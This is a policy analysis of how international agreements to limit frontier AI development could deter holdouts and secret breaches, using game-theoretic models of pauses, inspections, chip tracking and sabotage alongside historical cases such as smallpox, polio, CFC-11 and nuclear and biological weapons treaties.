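Any one of 44 named states can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and requires ratification by all 44, which had nuclear reactors at the time. By 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, but the treaty was still not in force because nine of the 44 were not among those that had ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but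 withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some influence even though it hasn't entered into force. Its monitoring stations operate, and only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. But on-site inspections under the treaty can't take place until it enters into force.

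A threshold can also let the last few countries needed to meet it demand more in return for ratifying. Barrett recounts that after the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. Meeting their demands increased participation but reduced what the treaty achieved.

For frontier AI, the right threshold depends on the aggregation rule. The benefits in the ten-state example add up, so seven members achieve something useful. With a common hazard, restraint by seven states is worth little if an eighth is racing, so governments would want the treaty to take effect only after every state able to build the most dangerous systems, each listed by name, had joined. That list may be short enough to make vetoes manageable. A treaty could also use two thresholds (my own suggestion). Inspections and a chip embargo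 against outsiders would begin once a few key suppliers had joined, and the costly limits on development would begin only when all the named states had.

### Sabotage and force

If no penalty is large enough, states could try to stop a rival's project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers can already do this, and that the threat deters any state from making a bid for AI dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making such a bid would first spy on the project and covertly disrupt it. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on power supplies and, in the end, bomb data centres.

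Sabotage works differently from a fine. If it succeeds early enough, the racer gets neither the prize nor the danger. Let K be the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage stops it in time. Racing then pays when

(1 − s)(g − p·L) > K

Suppose the optimist in the ten-state example would gain 1, before costs, from a project that costs 0.2 (own illustration). The threat of sabotage deters it only if the sabotage is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. If the project costs 0.05, that likelihood must be above 95 per cent. Sabotage is therefore a much better deterrent against huge, expensive data centres than against the smaller, cheaper projects that improved algorithms may eventually allow.

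Rendall and colleagues doubt that such threats are credible between the United States and China. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly here. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

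But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack may therefore fail to prevent a race early on and still lead to war near its end.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. The treaty would authorise members to go beyond sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, armed force against any state moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. This departs from the ordinary rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. MIRI argues that one builder is enough to endanger everyone, so the decision to stay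 outside the treaty can't be left to each state alone.

If both superpowers were members, the coalition would be far stronger than almost any outsider, and the risk of escalation would be lower than in a contest between the two. The draft would be weakest if one of the superpowers left. The other would then face the same nuclear-armed rival as under mutual sabotage, and attacking it would be no less dangerous even though the treaty gave it the right to do so.

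### Who does the punishing

Deterring a defector protects every state that keeps to the limit, so punishment is itself a public good, and states can free-ride on those that punish. Suppose the optimist has exceeded the limit, and each of the other nine states can impose a penalty of 0.25 on it, losing 0.1 itself, until the optimist returns to the limit (own illustration). The penalties must total more than 1 to bring it back, which takes five states, so each of the nine would prefer to be among the four that don't punish.

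Such free-riding is less of a problem when punishing benefits the countries that do it, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. It is worse when the costs fall on a few countries. When Russia violated the treaty in the 1990s, it was the main supplier of ozone-depleting substances to at least 20 other countries with economies in transition, according to *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996). Those countries would have suffered most from a cut in trade. The treaty's members still adopted a decision on the case over Russia's objections, and according to Barrett, their implicit threat of trade restrictions worked.

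Countries' efforts to punish a defector combine differently depending on the method. Tariffs roughly add up, so losing one participant weakens them but doesn't make them useless. Chip denial is closer to a weakest-link good among the countries that chips can pass through, because a single country that doesn't check its buyers can supply a defector. Sabotage is a best-shot good, because the state with the best intelligence and cyber forces can protect everyone by acting alone. But that state also has to face the retaliation alone, so even states that want the defector's project stopped may wait for someone else to do it.

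Those who would punish a defector need a reason to do so after the breach. If the defector can still shut down its project, sanctions may persuade it to, which would justify their cost. But no penalty can undo the harm once it has published the weights of a dangerous model or finished building a superintelligence. The other parties might still punish it to deter future defectors, but a government planning such a breach could reasonably doubt that they would.

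## How long the others have to answer a secret breach

A penalty can't deter a secret breach if the state planning it expects to succeed before anyone finds out. Nuclear negotiators knew this problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) recounts an American assessment of how to verify the START treaty. According to that assessment, the United States had to gather information, judge how much a violation mattered, and have countermeasures ready in time.

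The response window is the time from the discovery of a secret breach until the others can no longer answer it. Suppose a secret AI project needs twelve months to gain an irreversible lead, and the other states need two months to restart their own development (own illustration). If inspectors find the project in month nine, the others still have three months, which is enough, but month eleven is too late. Since nobody knows when a discovery will come, Gan counts the window from the start of the breach and subtracts the time needed to respond, which here gives inspectors ten months to find the project.

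### A pause that gets easier to break

Gan's paper offers a test for agreements such as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as part of its scenario *AI 2040*. The group, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, advocates a temporary pause to build safeguards, according to Semafor. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put all the chips, new and old, in data centres that each side can audit.

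In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods developed by the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed a, the follower closes a gap of G in

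(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower at first advances 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion (own illustration). It would catch up in six months if that speed held, but because diffusion fades, it takes about twelve.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as AI and computing power improve. Gan takes the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project as inputs. The model matches them only if about 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start comes from diffusion.

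Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, this doubles research capacity every year. The longer the follower waits to break the pause, the less time it then needs to catch up with a leader that is still pausing. It needs 12 months if it breaks the pause at the start, 8.6 months if it does so after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breach would find one that began at the start before the follower caught up, but would be too late for one that began a year into the pause.

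### What both sides would pay for inspections

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond. A country that waits while the other races gets 0.6. Without inspections, these payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections find a secret breach at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that finds a breach in time restarts its own development, since racing brings it 1 and waiting only 0.6. The breaker then gets 1 instead of 3.2. Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it when

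2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

This requires only a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery. With a 12-month window, inspections that take 31 months on average to find a breach are enough. In a related argument about hardware, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that a verification system can deter a state from cheating without making every secret computation impossible, because a state that cheats also wants to stay hidden.

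Each country pays 27m for inspections, which it accepts only if that is no more than the 1.5 it gains when both countries pause instead of racing. When there is less time to answer a breach, inspections have to work faster and therefore cost more.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of deterring a breach | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
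| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspections could still deter a breach after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Gan's other cases show how far this date moves:

| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation possible until month |
|---|---|---|
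| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Inspections at half the cost | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Inspections at double the cost | 13.8 | Never |
| One month needed to restart development | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 | 10.9 |

With matched safety research, the follower commits to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay more for inspections and are less tempted to breach it. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a breach begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart, so the figure of 31.8 doesn't mark a collapse. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

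Deterrence in this sense still leaves a lot of danger. If a government breaks the pause anyway, perhaps because it is as optimistic as the one among the ten states, it has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require inspections six times as intensive, which would cost each country about 5.2, far more than its gain of 1.5 (own calculation). Where a single breach could be catastrophic, governments would want much more certainty than Gan's two countries are willing to pay for.

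### How much the dates depend on the inputs

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. The example starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, a lower level of capability than the one at which Plan A would pause. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible.

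The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and the leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, cooperation is possible only until month 12.4.

In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader but still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating therefore makes sense for the follower only if it can use a temporary lead for something, such as military pressure. The main example, however, treats overtaking the leader as decisive.

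Gan's game also assumes a less dangerous race than the scenario it draws on, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of the 80 per cent in the simulations. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would therefore not believe the leader's threat to restart, and no inspections could deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. States that could answer a breach with penalties instead of a race would have less of this problem.

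Similar rivals have less time to respond, and this result seems to depend least on the chosen numbers. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and still lags by six months, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up when the pause begins, instead of 12. Cooperation between two such countries never begins at the main example's inspection cost, but it can at half that cost.

### What inspectors can find

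The window shrinks in Gan's model because the cheater's computing power keeps growing, but a hidden stock of chips might not grow. This report's own calculation from Gan's equations ignores diffusion and assumes a secret project that starts six months behind with a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the project's stock of chips grows as fast as everyone else's, it needs about 11 months to catch up if it starts when the pause does, and under 4 months if it starts two years later. If it gets no new chips, it needs about 16 months whenever it starts. Keeping new chips out of secret projects would therefore stop the window from shrinking, as long as nobody's algorithms improved.

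*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking new chips is feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors can also monitor chips whose location they know and cut the power if in doubt. Finding chips that are already hidden is much harder. The table uses the paper's figures and measures size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

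| Size of site | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can reveal a steady load of 10 MW, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also appear in them, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit is based on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

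This assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If a state is, secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might generate the power in secret.

Sales records help narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. A large secret project could therefore start with existing chips, even if inspectors tracked every new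 one.

More efficient hardware makes a secret project easier to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that AI supercomputers' computing power per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, while Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of about 1.6 for chips. If a secret project could get new chips after a five-year pause, a site that needs 10 MW today would need between 1 and 2.3 MW for the same computing power (own calculation). The site would be well below the size that satellites reliably detect.

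Algorithmic progress has a similar effect because it reduces the computing power that a breach needs. To illustrate, suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today and the requirement halves every year. After five years it needs about 3,100. A limit on computing power would have to fall at the same rate. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty could slow this progress. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. Satellites can't find sites that small, so inspectors would have to know where the chips were from the start.

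Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their work covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete system could miss a breach that needed fewer chips.

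*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, but that research now could make future verification cheaper and less intrusive. If Gan's model is roughly right, that research would also help an agreement last longer.

### Rules built into the chips

A limit can rely on inspectors, or on chips that refuse to do forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to compare the two. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, winning a race is worth V, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and f is the first defector's chance of winning an otherwise safe race, breaking the agreement does not pay when

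V × (1 − d) × f < 1

If V is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, f must be below 74 per cent. The limit's design affects f because it determines what a defector starts with and how quickly its rival can follow.

When the limit relies on inspections, everyone's chips can still do forbidden work, so a rival that discovers a breach can start the same work at once, and f stays fairly close to one half. But both then have a great deal of computing power ready for a very fast and dangerous race.

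Built-in rules make it harder to start a breach. But if one state finds a flaw that unlocks its own chips, its rival's chips stay locked, and f could be much higher. With the same V and d, a breach is worth 0.74 if f is 55 per cent and 1.08 if f is 80 per cent, which is more than keeping the agreement is worth (own illustration). The time the rival needs to unlock its chips also reduces the time it has to respond. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

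Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on inspections would probably be more stable. They think built-in rules would be better if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the limit, but they don't find that plausible at present. Chips that need a regular licence to keep working could also help with a weakness of inspections. If a government claimed to have lost chips that it had actually moved to a secret site, the others could refuse to renew their licences.

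The 74 per cent threshold is probably too generous, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 68 per cent (own calculation). Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness. The threshold also depends heavily on V, the value of winning, and is only 56 per cent if V is 2.

### When inspections are a danger themselves

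A state that wants to keep to a limit may still refuse inspections, even if they are cheap and reliable. Gan cites a 2020 article in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security.

An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a rival trains its models, and a list of every large site would help anyone planning sabotage. Leaked methods would also make AI capabilities spread faster, so inspections meant to catch a breach could shorten the time available to answer one. Plan A would make research transparent, which might have the same effect.

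Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, so the model leaves out this danger. If each country gave away secrets worth as much to it as the inspections cost, the total cost would double, and cooperation would never begin in the main example (own inference).

Baker and colleagues want devices that check a rival's claims without revealing its models, data or code. They would also exempt small-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Both sides would still have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build its own security processor. Every chip would pass its data through both processors and lock if they disagreed. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around the two processors.

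### More than two parties

Gan's model and Aarne and Petrie's both have two players, so extending them to more states is inference. With more states, inspections have to be fast enough for whichever state could break out soonest. If three followers need 12, 9 and 5 months to catch up with the leader, inspections designed for the one that needs 12 months won't deter the one that needs 5.

The cost of monitoring may also rise as more countries join. In Gan's example, each country in effect pays to watch one other. If a third country joined and watching two cost twice as much, no agreement would begin unless each country also gained more from cooperating. A shared inspectorate would avoid much of the duplication. More members would also mean more intelligence services looking for breaches. If one service would take 13 years on average to find a secret project, five such services searching independently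 would take about 31 months. But each would be tempted to leave the searching to the others.

Restarting development in response to a breach also becomes riskier as more countries join the agreement. With two countries, it leads to a race between them, but with ten, the other nine might all restart. If their projects create separate hazards, the response could add more danger than the breach did. The countries would do better to agree in advance which of them would restart and which would only impose penalties.

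A state outside the agreement doesn't have to admit inspectors. Even if that state had no plans to build frontier AI, a member could hide chips there or rent computing power there under another company's name. The other members would then have to control which chips entered the country, or rely on spies to find out how they were used.

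## What past treaties show about holdouts and cheats

Governments have faced holdouts and secret breaches before, in fighting disease, protecting the ozone layer, and limiting nuclear and biological weapons. Most of the world cooperated in each of these efforts, but the damage done by those who stayed out or cheated varied greatly. The aggregation rule explains only part of that variation.

### Smallpox

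Eradicating a disease is close to a pure weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, gives the condition. If one infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of its people reaches

1 − 1/R₀

For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share of people who must be immune to stop its spread is about 83 per cent. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which pushes the share above 90 per cent. The world gets rid of either disease only if the country with the lowest vaccination rate reaches the required share.

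The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), agreed unanimously a year later but provided little money. About 30 countries stopped the disease over the next seven years. WHO began a more intensive campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

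According to Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, the smallpox eradication campaign cost $298 million, of which $98 million came from outside the affected countries. It saved the world about $1.4 billion a year. India gained mainly because fewer people fell ill. The United States, which already had no smallpox, saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. Rich countries together gained about $350 million a year, so they would have recovered all the outside money in under four months (own calculation).

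Miller and colleagues put the benefits at 159 times the total cost, while Barrett gives a ratio of about 90 to 1. The choice of discount rate could account for most of the gap. If the yearly savings last forever, a rate of 3 per cent gives 159 to 1 and a rate of 5 per cent gives 95 to 1 (own calculation). On either figure, every country had a strong reason to take part. India's first attempt failed for administrative reasons, and it needed outside help with organisation more than it needed persuasion.

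Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. Barrett reports that its first budget passed by only two votes, and that for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Vaccination followed the weakest-link rule, but the fund was a summation good, which depends on the total contributed, and countries free-rode on it.

Eradicating other diseases may not be as worthwhile for every country. Suppose ten countries would each gain 3 from eradication, and the last one with the disease would have to spend 5 to eliminate it (own illustration). The ten together would be 25 better off, but the last country would lose 2 unless the others paid it. Barrett adds that the last country's incentive to eliminate the disease weakens as its neighbours succeed, because fewer infections cross its borders. In the sea wall example, by contrast, the neighbours' higher walls did not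 protect the household with the low stretch.

Biology helped too. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes that the virus lived only in humans, the illness was easy to recognise, and one dose of an easily made vaccine gave lasting protection. Health workers could find each new case, isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around them.

### Polio

The World Health Assembly set out to eradicate polio in 1988, when the disease was paralysing about 1,000 people a day in 125 countries. By 2003 there were fewer than four cases a day and polio was endemic in only six countries, but the campaign then broke down in northern Nigeria.

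Local leaders in Kano state, Nigeria, claimed that the polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) counts five states that boycotted the vaccine in 2003, while *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) counts three. Kano's boycott lasted longest, about a year. The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national programme because it expected the money to be wasted, just as contributors to a weakest-link good hold back once the lowest contribution has fallen.

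Miller and colleagues report that polio spread from Nigeria to ten other African countries and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia, though elsewhere in the chapter they give a lower figure of nine countries. Polio became established again in several of these countries, including Chad and Sudan. Health workers had to run special vaccination campaigns across areas with more than 300 million people.

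Kano gained nothing material from its boycott, and its own children were the first to suffer. Its leaders acted on a false belief about the vaccine, much as the optimist among the ten states acted on a mistaken estimate of the danger. Ghinai and colleagues attribute the length of the boycott largely to local rumours and to prominent men whose views outsiders had misunderstood or underestimated. Persuasion eventually ended the boycott, and in 2020 WHO certified Africa free of wild polio.

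Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are now gone. The third remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

| Country | Cases in 2024 | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2026, to 25 October | Latest count for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 21 | 42 | 50 (early November) |
| Pakistan | 74 | 31 | 7 | 11 (1 December) |

The first three columns of figures come from WHO, as reported in ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026). The latest counts come from Pakistani press reports that the Indian news agency IANS carried in *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) and *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

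The Taliban have barred vaccinators from going house to house since autumn 2024. Families have to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites, and many can't, as a former UNICEF official explains in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026). The Taliban began a campaign in November to reach nearly 13 million children, but did not say whether it would include home visits.

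Afghanistan and Pakistan each trace some of their polio cases to the other. Afghan officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), while Pakistani officials have genetically linked three of their cases to Afghanistan. Pakistan's government wants to eradicate the disease, but gunmen kidnapped several polio workers and killed two police officers on their way to guard a vaccination team in the first week of November. A weak link can therefore be a group that its government doesn't control.

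Polio is much harder to detect than smallpox, and that explains its persistence better than the weakest-link structure of eradication, which Caparrós and Finus think is the main reason. Smallpox eradication had the same structure and succeeded within about ten years of the intensified campaign. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, and in Sudan the virus circulated for more than three years while the country's surveillance results looked entirely satisfactory. The oral vaccine also contains a live virus that occasionally becomes dangerous again, so countries can't be sure they will be able to stop vaccinating, which makes the reward for finishing less certain.

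Most of the fall in polio cases has lasted despite the holdouts. The 61 cases in the last column of the table are about as many as the world had every ninety minutes in 1988 (own calculation). Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, but the number of paralysed children is closer to a sum over countries. The holdouts have still prevented eradication, which would let everyone stop paying for vaccination.

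### A secret source of CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to end production by 2010, well after rich countries had to. In May 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air was falling much more slowly than it should. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production, so somebody was evidently making it in secret.

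In 2019 a second team used air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The origin of the rest is unknown, partly because few stations are placed to detect emissions from other parts of the world. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

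The ozone layer responds to the total amount of such gases in the air, so its protection is a summation good. Worldwide CFC-11 emissions peaked in the 1980s at around 350,000 tonnes a year. The unexpected increase equalled about 4 per cent of that peak (own calculation) and left the benefit of everyone else's restraint almost intact. No other country had a reason to start producing again, since each tonne avoided still did as much good as before.

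The breach was also fairly easy to correct. The cheats were companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain from protecting them. It stepped up inspections, and other governments never had to use trade restrictions. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase. But foam made in those years will keep leaking gas for decades.

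This case is encouraging, but even though the gas itself revealed the cheating, the first published report came about five years after the increase began. An AI project with a response window of ten months would have finished long before that report.

### Nuclear weapons outside the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids them to all other members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. Pakistan began its own tests 17 days after India's first test of 1998. Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, but experts generally believe it has had them since the late 1960s. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006.

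These four states gained a great deal, because a nuclear arsenal makes a country far more dangerous to invade. North Korea's leaders could compare their position with that of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his weapons programme in 2003 and lost power and his life in 2011 after NATO intervened in a civil war.

The penalties were uneven. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. India's 1974 nuclear test led exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, so the holdout kept its weapons and regained much of the trade. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, in each case before the target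 had built a weapon.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa dismantled six weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory by the end of 1996.

Restraint survived partly because each new arsenal creates mostly separate hazards. If Brazil had built nuclear weapons after India's test, it would have added a danger in South America without becoming any safer from India. Its main rival, Argentina, had no bomb either, and the two countries opened their nuclear programmes to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s. The breaches that did spread passed between rivals. China's first test in 1964 strengthened the case for a bomb in India, and India's test in 1974 did the same in Pakistan.

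Alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea could have built their own but rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret weapons work. Historians disagree about how much the treaty itself restrained countries. The number of nuclear states is low partly because few countries had the money, skills and motive to build a bomb.

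The security of nuclear technology is more of a weakest-link good, and a holdout did wider damage there. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build his country's bomb, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. Model weights raise a similar problem, but a buyer of weights gets the finished product.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

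The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the official copies of the treaty, created Biopreparat within about two years of signing. Biopreparat officially did civilian research but secretly developed weapons. The whole Soviet weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

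In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States made its suspicions public in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to demand access to the site. A member of the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

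The breach became clear only when people from inside the programme talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev the following year, apparently to avoid weakening him or endangering other arms agreements. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature. Russia agreed to mutual visits, but these ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw its main military laboratories.

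It is hard to say what the Soviet Union gained. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, and the country already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Former participants have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. As in a stag hunt, both sides would have done better if both had held back, but the Soviets had no trustworthy evidence that the Americans were doing so.

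The United States and Britain did not restart their programmes, even when they became fairly sure of the breach. They had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. In the defection condition, g was small for them, so they had no reason to defect too, whatever the aggregation rule was.

But their restraint gave limited protection. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so Sverdlovsk remained a local disaster. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the programme also produced smallpox virus by the tonne. If that virus had escaped, it could have reached any country. Smallpox became more dangerous as a weapon as populations stopped vaccinating after 1980, so the success of the eradication campaign, which the Soviet Union itself had proposed, increased what a state could gain by secretly keeping a stock.

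### How the cases compare with a limit on AI

These four cases show which features were associated with lasting damage, but they can't show how often treaties fail, because they were picked for contrast rather than at random.

| Case | Main aggregation rule | Gain to the holdout or cheat | Visibility | Reversibility | Harm to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | Weakest-link | Almost none | Low at first, then clear | High, at a cost | Paralysed children |
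| CFC-11 | Summation | Small savings | Clear after about five years | High, apart from old foam | Slight |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly separate hazards | Large | High after a test, lower before | Low | Sanctions and risk of attack |
| Biological weapons | Weakest-link for contagious germs | Doubtful | Very low | Partial, since knowledge remains | Deaths at Sverdlovsk |

Of these cases, nuclear weapons are the closest to AI in what a defector stands to gain, though AI could also bring commercial wealth that a bomb does not. The Chinese foam makers are therefore a poor guide, since no government was willing to give up much to protect them. How visible an AI project is depends on its size. A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a reactor, but a smaller project could look as ordinary from outside as a Biopreparat institute did. Whether a defection can be reversed also varies, since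 a government can stop a training run but cannot recall published weights.

Harm to those responsible did little to prevent any of these breaches. Kano's leaders thought the vaccine was the danger, and the Soviet programme continued for more than a decade after Sverdlovsk. A small AI accident might also fail to convince a sceptical government, especially one that could conceal it.

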